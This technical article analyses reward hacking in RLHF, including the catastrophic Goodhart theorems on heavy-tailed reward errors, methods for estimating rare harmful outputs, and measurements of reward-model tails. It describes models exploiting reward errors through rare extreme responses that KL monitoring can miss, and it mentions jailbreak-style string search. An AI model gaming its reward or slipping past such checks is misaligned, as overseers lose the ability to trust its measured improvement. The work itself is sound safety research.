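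Training on one kind of response can generalize, changing how often a model gives other responses that never appeared in training. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives two examples. In one, a small Llama model was trained on medical advice, 5 percent of it bad. It then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage roughly once in 10,000 responses. In the other, OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly harmful request in all of 50,000 samples. After reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, it complied about once in 100 samples.

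The second change could have required very little KL divergence. If the model originally complied six times in 100,000, about the highest rate plausible after 50,000 straight refusals, the minimum KL on that prompt is 0.04 nats. If it complied once in a billion, the minimum is 0.15 nats. But Goodfire sampled at a reduced temperature and dropped the least likely tokens, so the compliance rate under the model's unmodified probabilities may have been higher than the samples suggest.

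### Estimating what sampling misses

KL does not show whether a particular rare output has become more common, so developers have to estimate that output's probability. If the probability is q, direct sampling produces the output once per 1/q responses on average. Wu and Hilton began work on alternatives with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which dealt with single-token outputs, and later methods handle whole responses.

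In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model rarely gives. They put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another language model judged the answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one false alarm on about 63 percent of requests, so the 74 percent figure is less certain than the 1.6 percent figure.

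They use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. They matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

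Reweighting works badly if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) therefore uses a series of mixtures between a model and a version of it that no longer refuses. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the mixture approaches the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original model's rate. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. They warn that the linear pattern is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

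Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply the idea to safety training. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities, continuing past the base model until the failure is common. They then estimate the line's height and slope from one batch of about 1,000 labeled responses. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to about one in 100,000. Reweighting the same batch was less accurate where the amplified model seldom reproduced the target's failures, and in one case gave a rate almost 80 times too low. The tests covered only short pieces of code from one model, Qwen3-8B.

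Reichherzer and colleagues use the two-outcome formula in reverse to choose where to take that batch. They measure KL from the base model, which needs no labels, treat all of it as kl(p, q), and solve for the approximate failure rate. This seems to work in their setting. For six fine-tuned versions of one model, on the same prompt, the failure rate was nearly the same function of KL across a ten-thousandfold range. KL tracked the failure rate well, presumably because the researchers moved each model in a direction that mainly affected that one failure. Ordinary training changes many things at once, so the same KL could come with almost no change in the failure rate.

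*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second model. Its method repeatedly cuts a response at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favors extreme scores. It then corrects for that bias. The paper tested the method by looking for very hard-to-read text from a tiny model trained on children's stories, and reached probabilities orders of magnitude below what about four million direct samples could show. The method needs a score that rises gradually toward the event, as a readability score does, and many safety failures have no such score.

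All of these methods require someone to specify the failure in advance. Goodfire's amplification is meant to find failures nobody has thought of. It exaggerates the difference between the models before and after training and samples from the result, and people then read the outputs. In the medical example, this raised the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 30. Goodfire cautions that the method finds such behaviors but overestimates how often they occur.

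An estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slight rewording. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had a five in a trillion chance of answering one request for ways to demean someone over their gender. That chance is far too low for their 10,000 direct samples to confirm. For a paraphrase of the request, they estimated a 0.15 percent chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation by extrapolating across prompts. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to elicit a behavior, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend it to the larger number of prompts expected in use. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a later analysis, finds that the method usually overestimates risk,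 which is the safer error. The method can underestimate risk when the test prompts miss a rare group on which the model often fails. This might happen if training had concentrated its change on one prompt in ten thousand.

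## The catastrophic Goodhart theorems on heavy-tailed reward errors

In the earlier example of a rewarded one-in-a-trillion output, the KL penalty cancelled almost all of the extra reward, but that calculation assumed a fixed bonus. If scores have no upper limit, a model could give responses with enormous scores so rarely that its KL stays near zero, yet still raise its average reward by any amount. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist when the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed, but not when it is light-tailed. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

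### What makes a tail heavy

Write F̄(t) for the probability that a response from the base model scores above t. The score is heavy-tailed if

e^(at) · F̄(t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution eventually lies above every decaying exponential curve, however slowly that curve falls. Distributions with power-law tails such as t⁻³ are heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal distribution. The normal distribution is not, and neither is the exponential distribution with mean 1, because its tail, e^(−t), falls faster than the exponential curve e^(−t/2). The definition places no condition on the probability of very low scores.

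Tails matter because the KL needed to make an event common depends on the logarithm of its original probability. For the exponential distribution, log(1/F̄(t)) equals t, so a score a thousand times as high has a logarithm a thousand times as large. For the power law t⁻³, the logarithm is 3·log t, which only doubles, from about 21 to 41, when the score rises from 1,000 to a million. Under the power law, a model can therefore get the same average reward with far less divergence by reaching a score of a million a thousandth as often as it would have to reach 1,000.

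### Any gain at any KL

Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and any positive numbers M and ε, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

The proof constructs that distribution. It first shifts the scores so that their mean under the base model is zero, then fixes a gain c and a threshold t larger than c. It multiplies the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor, chosen so that these responses have a total probability of c/t, and scales down the probabilities of all other responses so that the total remains 1.

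This moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from below the threshold to above it. Responses above the threshold score more than t on average, and those below it score less than zero on average, so the mean rises by more than

(c/t − F̄(t)) · t = c − t·F̄(t).

Because the mean is finite, t·F̄(t) goes to zero as t grows. In the limit the gain is at least c.

The likelihood ratio takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold, so the KL is kl(p, q) from the previous section, with p = c/t and q = F̄(t). The term for responses below the threshold vanishes as t grows, because their total probability approaches 1 under both models. The term for responses above it, (c/t)·log[(c/t)/F̄(t)], is at most (c/t)·log(1/F̄(t)), since c/t is below 1. Because the tail is heavy, for any a > 0, F̄(t) exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then log(1/F̄(t)) is less than at, and the term is less than (c/t)·at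 = ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL goes to zero. Choosing c above M and then a large enough t proves the theorem.

Suppose the probability of a score above t is exactly t⁻³ for t above 1, which gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Let the trained model score above t with probability 10/t.

| Threshold t | Base model's probability of exceeding t | Trained model's probability | Gain in mean score | KL (nats) |
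|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The gain is near 15 instead of 10 because responses above the threshold score 1.5t on average. With light tails, the same gain requires a minimum KL divergence, whatever the threshold. For a standard normal score, the minimum for raising the mean by 15 is 15²/2 = 112.5 nats, reached by shifting the whole distribution by 15. For an exponential score with mean 1, the minimum is 15 − log 16, or about 12 nats, reached by stretching the distribution until its mean is 16.

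The gain can even rise while the KL falls. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, by giving scores above a threshold t a total probability of t^(−0.8). If we do the same with the earlier power law, raising the threshold from 100,000 to ten billion increases the gain from 15 to 150 and reduces the KL from 0.0024 to 0.0000005 nats.

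Real language models have a limited context length, so they have only finitely many possible responses, and any score on those responses has a maximum. Strictly speaking, such a score can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over the range it covers. That seems reasonable, because a finite range rules out the limit in the theorem but still allows very large gains at very small KL. For example, if the power law stopped at ten million, the gain in the last row of the table would be 14.9 instead of 15.0.

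### From scores to a language model

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions of numbers to models that write text token by token. It relies on two features of RLHF: the current text and the next token fully determine the new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on whether its score exceeds t. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the new and original distributions of responses equals the KL between the corresponding distributions of scores. A language model produces the new distribution if, after any partial text, it gives each next token a probability equal to the total probability of all responses that begin with that text followed by the token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with that text. By the chain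 rule, the KL at the separate tokens adds up to the KL of the whole response, which is as small as we like, and the per-token average is even smaller.

The result holds even if reward errors are heavy-tailed on only one kind of prompt. If such prompts make up one percent of the distribution and the model changes only on them, the average reward gain and the average KL are each a hundredth of their values on those prompts. Since the gain on those prompts can be arbitrarily large while the KL is arbitrarily small, the same is true of the averages.

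Theorem 3 proves that suitable next-token probabilities exist. Whether training would find them is a separate question.

### What happens to true utility

According to Theorem 2, a limit on KL also limits the mean of a light-tailed score, and the gain in the mean goes to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues argue that the way to reach a given mean with the least KL is to multiply each response's probability by an exponential function of its score, and that the resulting mean is finite if the tail is light. The argument skips a step, because if the score is exponentially distributed, a large enough multiplier in the exponent makes the reweighted probabilities sum to infinity.

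The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which gave the earlier bound for sub-Gaussian scores, supplies a complete proof. *Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy* (2019) derives from it a bound that applies to any score s. If m is the mean of s under the base model, the gain in the mean is at most

(KL + log E[exp(λ(s − m))]) / λ, for every λ > 0,

where E averages over the base model's responses. If that average is finite for even one λ, the gain has a limit. For small λ the logarithm shrinks in proportion to λ², so setting λ = √KL makes the whole bound go to zero with the KL. (A tail that falls in very irregular steps can fail the test for heaviness in the paper and still make the average infinite for every λ. Defining a heavy tail as one for which the average is always infinite removes this exception.)

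Kwa and colleagues apply Theorem 3 to the proxy reward U and Theorem 2 to the true utility V. If V is light-tailed and reward errors make U heavy-tailed, some models have a KL near zero and an arbitrarily high proxy reward, while their true utility approaches a value no higher than the base model's. This corollary holds even if the reward error X depends on V. In the last row of the table, the proxy reward has risen by 15. If V is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, its mean can have moved by at most 0.024σ, so nearly all of the measured improvement must be error.

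### The penalized objective has no maximum

The formula for the optimal trained model leads to the failure by a shorter route. The earlier derivation of that formula shows that the penalized objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), where Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the base model's responses. Its best possible value is therefore

β · log E[exp(U/β)].

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces this identity, known as Gibbs' variational principle, to a book Gibbs published in 1902. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) notes that the model π* attains the best value when the average is finite.

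When U is heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every β, because it is at least exp(t/β)·F̄(t) for any threshold t, and by the definition of heavy-tailed that product grows without limit as t increases. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) proves that the identity still holds, with both sides infinite. The proof caps the reward at b, applies the identity to the capped reward, and raises b. Each capped problem has an optimal model, which does at least as well under the uncapped reward, and the optimal values grow without limit as b rises. So no trained model is optimal for the uncapped reward, however large β is.

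This result alone does not imply a small KL. With the same power law and β = 1, a model that always scores above a million has a KL of 41 nats and gains about 1.5 million in reward, so the penalty barely affects its objective. The model in the last row of the table gains only 15. With a fixed penalty per nat, the objective therefore favors exploiting the error all the time, and anyone monitoring KL would notice. Accordingly, Kwa and colleagues say that low-KL models are only one family of high performers, and that reward and KL would more likely grow together.

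If the KL is instead capped at 0.1 nats, the model can score above a million in 0.29 percent of its responses, for a gain of about 4,300. As that score threshold rises, the possible gain increases without limit. The cap forces the exploit to be rare but does not limit the proxy reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that a cap on Rényi divergence does limit it for some heavy-tailed rewards.

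### The exponential borderline

Theorem 4, the optimistic counterpart, states that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true utility of the optimal model goes to infinity as β goes to zero. A developer could then get as much true utility as they wanted by weakening the penalty, despite the errors in the reward.

The exponential distribution counts as light-tailed, so the theorem ought to cover it. Let X be exponential with mean 1 and let V be standard normal. Because they are independent, the average in the identity splits into two factors:

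E[exp(U/β)] = E[exp(X/β)] · E[exp(V/β)].

The factor for V is exp(1/(2β²)), which is always finite. The factor for X is β/(β − 1) if β is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum when β is at or below the scale of the error, which is 1.

A model can raise the objective without changing true utility V by stretching the error until its mean is 1 + y. This increases the reward by y at a KL of y − log(1 + y), so the objective rises by (1 − β)·y + β·log(1 + y). If β is 1 or less, that increase grows without limit as y grows. Unlike the failure in Theorem 1, this one happens at large KL.

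For β above 1, an optimal model exists, in which the true utility V is normal with mean 1/β and the error X is exponential with mean β/(β − 1). As β falls toward 1, the average error goes to infinity, but the average true utility approaches 1. If KL is capped rather than penalized, the best model has the same form, with β set to the value above 1 that meets the cap.

| KL cap (nats) | Gain in V, exponential error | Gain in X, exponential error | Gain in V, standard normal error |
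|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 12 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 104 | 10 |

A cap works here in that it limits the proxy reward and lets true utility, V, improve a little. But V never gains more than one standard deviation, however much KL the developer allows, whereas it has no such limit when the error is normally distributed.

Theorem 4 is therefore false as stated, and its proof has two gaps that make it fail in the exponential case. First, it assumes that an optimal model exists for each β, but here none exists for any β up to 1. Second, it splits the average of V at the median score, which puts the average of V under the trained model on both sides of an inequality, and then assumes that the one on the right is infinite. The theorem is about this same average, so the argument is circular.

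The theorem holds under a stronger condition, that the averages of exp(λX) and exp(λV) are finite for every positive λ. Roughly, this means that both tails fall faster than any exponential. An optimal model then exists for every β. Because X and V are independent and exp(U/β) is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), the optimal model's distribution of V is the original one reweighted by exp(V/β), whatever the distribution of the errors. Let Λ(λ) = log E[exp(λV)]. The reweighted mean of V is the slope of Λ at λ = 1/β. Since Λ is convex and Λ(0) = 0, its slope at λ is at least Λ(λ)/λ, which goes to infinity as λ grows if V has no upper limit. Normal errors satisfy the stronger condition, so the theorem holds in the most familiar case.

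### Selecting for high reward

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler model of optimization, conditioning on high reward, which keeps the base model's responses only if they score at least t. Theorems 5 and 6 describe how average true utility changes as t rises. Both assume that X and V are independent.

Conditioning on X + V ≥ t multiplies the probability of each true utility v by a weight proportional to F̄_X(t − v), where F̄_X(x) is the probability that the error X exceeds x. The faster this tail falls, the more strongly selection favors a higher V. If the error has the power-law tail t⁻³ and the threshold is 1,000, a response with V = 3 gets only 1.009 times the weight of one with V = 0. With an exponential error of mean 1, the ratio is e³, about 20, at every threshold. With a standard normal error, it is already above 10¹¹ at a threshold of 10.

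Theorem 5 covers the flat case. It requires the error X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as one error does, because a large sum nearly always comes from one extreme error. The true utility V must have a finite mean and a tail lighter than the error's by a factor of more than t. Under these conditions, average true utility returns to the base model's value as t goes to infinity.

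The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. Near zero, the weights are almost equal, so V keeps its original distribution. Very low values of V are too rare to matter. Values near t or above it are also too rare, because V has the lighter tail. In between, V and X would both have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one extreme error.

Theorem 6 covers errors for which F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) goes to zero, and concludes that average true utility goes to infinity if V has no upper limit. The exponential distribution meets the conditions of neither theorem, since its ratio stays at 1/e. If V is standard normal, weighting by e^v shifts its mean to 1 in the limit, the same ceiling as under the KL penalty. Theorem 4 has no condition like Theorem 6's requirement on this ratio.

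These results concern large KL divergence. Keeping only the responses that pass a threshold gives a divergence of log(1/P), where P is the probability of passing, and this grows without limit as the threshold rises. Theorem 5 therefore describes a second way to gain nothing from a heavy-tailed proxy, in which the divergence from the base model is large and the response is different every time.

The theorems also describe a limit, so utility can rise before it falls. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with independent utility and error, in most cases with utility's standard deviation set to twice the error's. With normal errors, true utility kept rising up to the largest n, 65,536. With lognormal or Student t errors, it typically rose at first, and in five of six cases it started to fall at an n of around 100 or 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy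 that its mean is infinite, utility never rose much above zero.

### Errors that depend on utility

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They also show that it is not enough to make the natural weaker assumption that the proxy is unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero at every level of true utility. In their counterexample, true utility V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and satisfies the weaker assumption.

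Selecting for a high proxy reward still favors responses of middling quality, because only they can have a large error. As the threshold rises, average true utility approaches 1, not zero as the paper states, because among the responses with errors, those with higher true utility pass the threshold more easily, and this advantage grows with the threshold. The optimal model under a KL penalty approaches the same value as β goes to zero. With both methods, utility stops rising at one standard deviation, even though every error is light-tailed.

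*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis of conditioning to dependent goals and errors. Conditioning still fails when the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, but in the paper's setting the expected value of the goal falls to zero faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. The rule that heavier error tails are worse therefore also depends on the goal and error being independent.

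### What "catastrophic" means

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that optimizing a proxy ends up no better for true utility than not optimizing at all, which is milder than the word suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. By that definition, the Kwa result is a case of the weak law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for the extreme of the strong kind, in which the expected value of the true goal goes to minus infinity.

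The models in Theorem 1 resemble the base model almost all the time. In the last row of the table, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses come from the base model's ordinary range, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The remaining one scores above a million. The theorem doesn't restrict what such a response contains, so it could be gibberish that the reward model misjudges, or it could be dangerous.

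The expected harm these rare responses can add depends on the tail of the harm distribution. If no response can do more than 1,000 units of harm, and one response in 100,000 changes from harmless to maximally harmful, expected harm rises by 0.01 units. Suppose instead that harm has no maximum but is exponentially distributed under the base model, with mean 1. The bound used to prove Theorem 2 applies to harm as well as utility, and it limits the rise in expected harm to about 0.024 units at a KL of 0.0003 nats.

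If harm follows the power law t⁻³, the whole table applies to harm. At the same 0.0003 nats, expected harm can rise from 1.5 units to 16.5, and a suitable choice of threshold and probability can make it rise by any amount. Training would favor such a model if the proxy reward were high where harm is high. In the extreme case where the true utility V is minus the harm and the error X is twice the harm, the proxy reward V + X equals the harm. Maximizing the proxy drives true utility toward minus infinity, even with the KL near zero.

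This case does not contradict the corollary, because the definition of a heavy tail covers only high values. A utility that is never very high but occasionally disastrous counts as light-tailed, so Theorem 2 prevents its mean from rising much but not from falling. For true utility to stay close to the base model's in both directions, very bad outcomes must have a light tail too. If V has a heavy upper tail, there are also models with a tiny KL and an enormous true utility, and KL alone cannot distinguish them from models that exploit errors.

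## Do real reward errors have heavy tails, and would training find the exploit?

Whether the catastrophic Goodhart theorems matter for a real training run depends on how heavy-tailed the reward error is. Nobody can observe that error directly, because nobody knows the true utility of every response, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the proxy reward instead. If the proxy is light-tailed, its error almost certainly is too. The error could still be heavy-tailed if the utility were also heavy-tailed and the two cancelled at the extremes, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

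### The 2024 tests

They tested two open reward models: a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

They judged the tails from plots. Two compare the sorted scores with what a normal or an exponential distribution would produce. Another shows the Hill estimator, which is the average of log(score/cutoff) over the scores above a cutoff. If the tail follows a power law t^(−a), the estimate settles near 1/a.

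Pythia's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier on the exponential plot. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores, which would match a tail of t⁻⁵, but it fluctuated among lower scores. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the result for Llama's texts. This seems right, since the theorems concern the distribution of scores under the base model, and RLHF doesn't start from a model that generates random tokens.

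Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the paper also used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets past a model's safety training, to search for high-scoring strings. After 1,000 iterations the best string scored 2.24, while Llama's texts averaged about −0.33. (The paper omits the minus sign, but its final figure requires one.) The model described earlier, which outputs this string 1 percent of the time at a KL of 13.35 nats, would raise average reward by only 0.026. If scores are normally distributed, keeping only the top-scoring responses at the same KL would raise it by 4.9 standard deviations.

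To raise the average reward by 1 at a KL of 0.1 nats, a string this improbable would have to score about 13,300. The search found nothing close to that. But testing a single string can understate how feasible an exploit is, because many other responses might score as high. Kwa and colleagues also note that they searched only a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause problems.

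### Later measurements and their limits

Later work mostly agrees with these results. *BEACON* (2025) finds that scores from a Nemotron reward model are roughly normal, with occasional low outliers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the upper tail is close to a normal distribution's across various prompts and models, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. In the same paper, a model trained to attack a 2025 reward model with odd token sequences got scores with a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's. This doesn't establish that the scores are heavy-tailed, because an exponential distribution also has a heavier tail than a normal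 one and isn't classed as heavy-tailed.

Some reported tail estimates apply only to bounded rewards. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) computes a tail index for each prompt from rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The index describes how the scores thin out near the maximum, so it doesn't describe scores that can grow without limit.

Even a well-chosen estimate can miss a heavy tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error for the usual shape parameter ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold. The parameter is 1/a for a power law t^(−a) and zero for an exponential tail. The top 1 percent of 16,000 scores is 160 scores, so the standard error is about 0.08 when ξ is zero. An estimate this precise would probably detect a tail of t⁻⁵, with ξ = 0.2, but might miss one of t⁻¹⁰, with ξ = 0.1. The lognormal distribution is also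 heavy-tailed in the theorems' sense although its ξ is zero, so even a perfect estimate of ξ = 0 would not show that the tail is light.

A deeper problem is that small-KL exploits can use one-in-a-trillion scores, and 16,000 samples carry no information about scores that rare. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for best-of-n sampling. A small heavy-tailed component can leave the observed curve unchanged and still make selection fail once n is large enough, so no finite pool of responses can guarantee what happens when n is larger than the pool.

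However, errors that are technically heavy-tailed can be harmless in practice. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with errors from Student t-distributions, all of which have power-law tails. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, true utility peaked and then fell as n increased. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, because the harm from a tail this thin would appear only at much larger n.

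Given these measurements, present reward models are probably light-tailed over the range sampled so far. The measurements are weaker evidence about rarer responses and no evidence about rewards from other sources. Kwa and colleagues point out that many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, and think future rewards might be too.

### Finite and clipped rewards

One reply to the theorems is that real rewards are bounded, and a developer can clip the scores to set a tighter limit. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. The amount of protection depends on where the bound lies.

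The power law t⁻³ from the previous section has a standard deviation of 0.87. If the KL is 0.1 nats and the developer clips scores at 10, Pinsker's inequality keeps the gain in the average score below about 2. At the same KL, a model with a cap of 1,000 can reach the cap in 0.68 percent of responses and raise its average by 6.8. With a cap of a million, it can gain about 2,900. A cap has to be within a few standard deviations of ordinary scores to limit the gain much, and the finite number of possible responses does not ensure a cap that low.

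Clipping also has to apply to each response's score rather than to the average. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward and subtracting the KL penalty makes matters worse when the reward is heavy-tailed. Once the average is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the best remaining way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL. Since a model can have a huge average reward at almost no KL, every near-optimal model stays close to the base model and has about the same true utility.

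Clipping rewards can misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and if rewards stop at a fixed limit, a large loss and a ruinous one can earn the agent the same reward. Clipping does little damage in other settings, such as Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 when training agents.

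Rescaling also preserves the order of the responses, so a response wrongly ranked first stays first. Gui and colleagues note that best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranks of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves its choices unchanged, even one that squeezes all scores into a narrow range. With a KL penalty, by contrast, squeezing the scores weakens the incentive to exploit an error.

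### Whether training would get there

The theorems prove only that such exploits exist. To learn one directly, training must first sample it, as with the rare outputs discussed earlier.

Under the same power law, the highest score among two million responses from the base model would typically be about 140. Training would never sample the scores above a million that allowed a gain of 15 at almost no KL. It could sample scores around 100, but the same gain would then require exploiting the error in 10 percent of responses, with a KL of about 1 nat. The version of the exploit that training could easily find is therefore the one a developer is most likely to notice.

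Training might still reach extreme scores in steps. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives higher scores to more repetitive responses. Training would make repetitive responses more common, and some of these would be even more repetitive and score higher, so training would reinforce them in turn. Training couldn't progress this way if the extreme score depended on an arbitrary string and partial matches didn't raise the score.

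Kwa and colleagues worry more about training with a fixed KL cap or target than with a fixed penalty per nat. In their simple model, training can adjust the quality of ordinary responses and the frequency and severity of exploits. Improving quality or making exploits more frequent uses up KL, but making exploits more severe takes very little extra if the tail is heavy. Once the proxy reward is large, giving up some quality loses far less reward than giving up exploits, so they think true utility is likely to end near the base model's. With the power law and a cap of 0.1 nats, exploits can add thousands to the average reward, whereas a sub-Gaussian utility can improve by at most 0.45 standard deviations. However, the argument again describes which policy would be optimal, and it assumes that severe exploits are available.

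When an early version of the result appeared online, a reader raised the more practical objection that training can learn an exploit from extreme rewards only if those rewards occur during training, where they should be trivial to catch as outliers. A response that occurs once in 10,000 samples must score about 10,000 standard deviations above the average to raise the average reward by one standard deviation. A run with two million samples would contain about 200 such responses, and anyone who plotted the highest reward in each batch would see them.

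One of the paper's authors called the criticism fair. The post had said that it could be impossible to tell such a model from the base model by watching its behavior, and the author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author still worried that future training methods might optimize so well that a model pursues high reward even in situations it never met in training, and that these methods might work in a way people cannot inspect, for instance if an agent learned from situations it simulated internally. The reader had already mentioned a case of this kind, in which a model comes to pursue reward for its own sake, works out the reward function and gives an extreme response without having practiced it. The reader considered this much more speculative, and it does require abilities that the theorems do not assume.

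For ordinary training that records every reward, the outlier reply seems sound when scores are enormous, but it doesn't help with errors of ordinary size.

### Harm without heavy tails

Errors of ordinary size are enough to make true utility fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. As optimization against a proxy continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted the change in gold score as d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, with a and b estimated separately for each method. The gold score returns to its starting value at four times the KL of the peak under the first formula and at about 7.4 times under the second.

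This decline is hard to reconcile with light-tailed errors that are independent of utility. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling never gets worse as n grows if the error is independent of utility and the logarithm of its density is concave, as with normal and exponential errors. One of those assumptions must fail, and Kwa and colleagues think it is independence, because responses chosen for a high error may also have features that people dislike. They also say that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models of Gao and colleagues might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

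Their counterexample showed that unbiased, light-tailed errors can stop utility from rising when the size of the error depends on utility. A small change to it makes utility fall. Suppose half of the base model's responses are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. The reward error is normal and averages zero for both, but its standard deviation is 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. This could happen if the reward model has seen few bad responses of certain kinds and scores them erratically.

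The optimal model under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a bad response by

exp(−2/β + 3/(2β²)).

The first term reflects the two-point gap in true utility, and the second reflects the extra variance of the errors on bad responses. With a strong penalty, the first term dominates and training helps, but the second term dominates when β falls below 3/4.

| KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy reward | Average true utility (base model: 0) |
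|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 7.7 | −0.90 |

The proxy reward rises throughout. True utility follows the pattern that Gao and colleagues observed and ends far below the base model's. This is worse than the outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic.

Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows in best-of-n sampling with normal errors, the true utility of the chosen response approaches whichever utility level has the most variable errors. This happens because, at a very high score s, the variance of the error affects the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while true utility affects it only in proportion to s. Of six simulated settings where the worst responses had the most variable errors, four showed a clear decline in true utility by n = 512, and in one of them selection ended up worse than picking at random. A proxy can fail this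 way and still rank most pairs correctly. For example, in one failing case it ranked 83 percent of pairs in the right order.

The reward doesn't need a wide range either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
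| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

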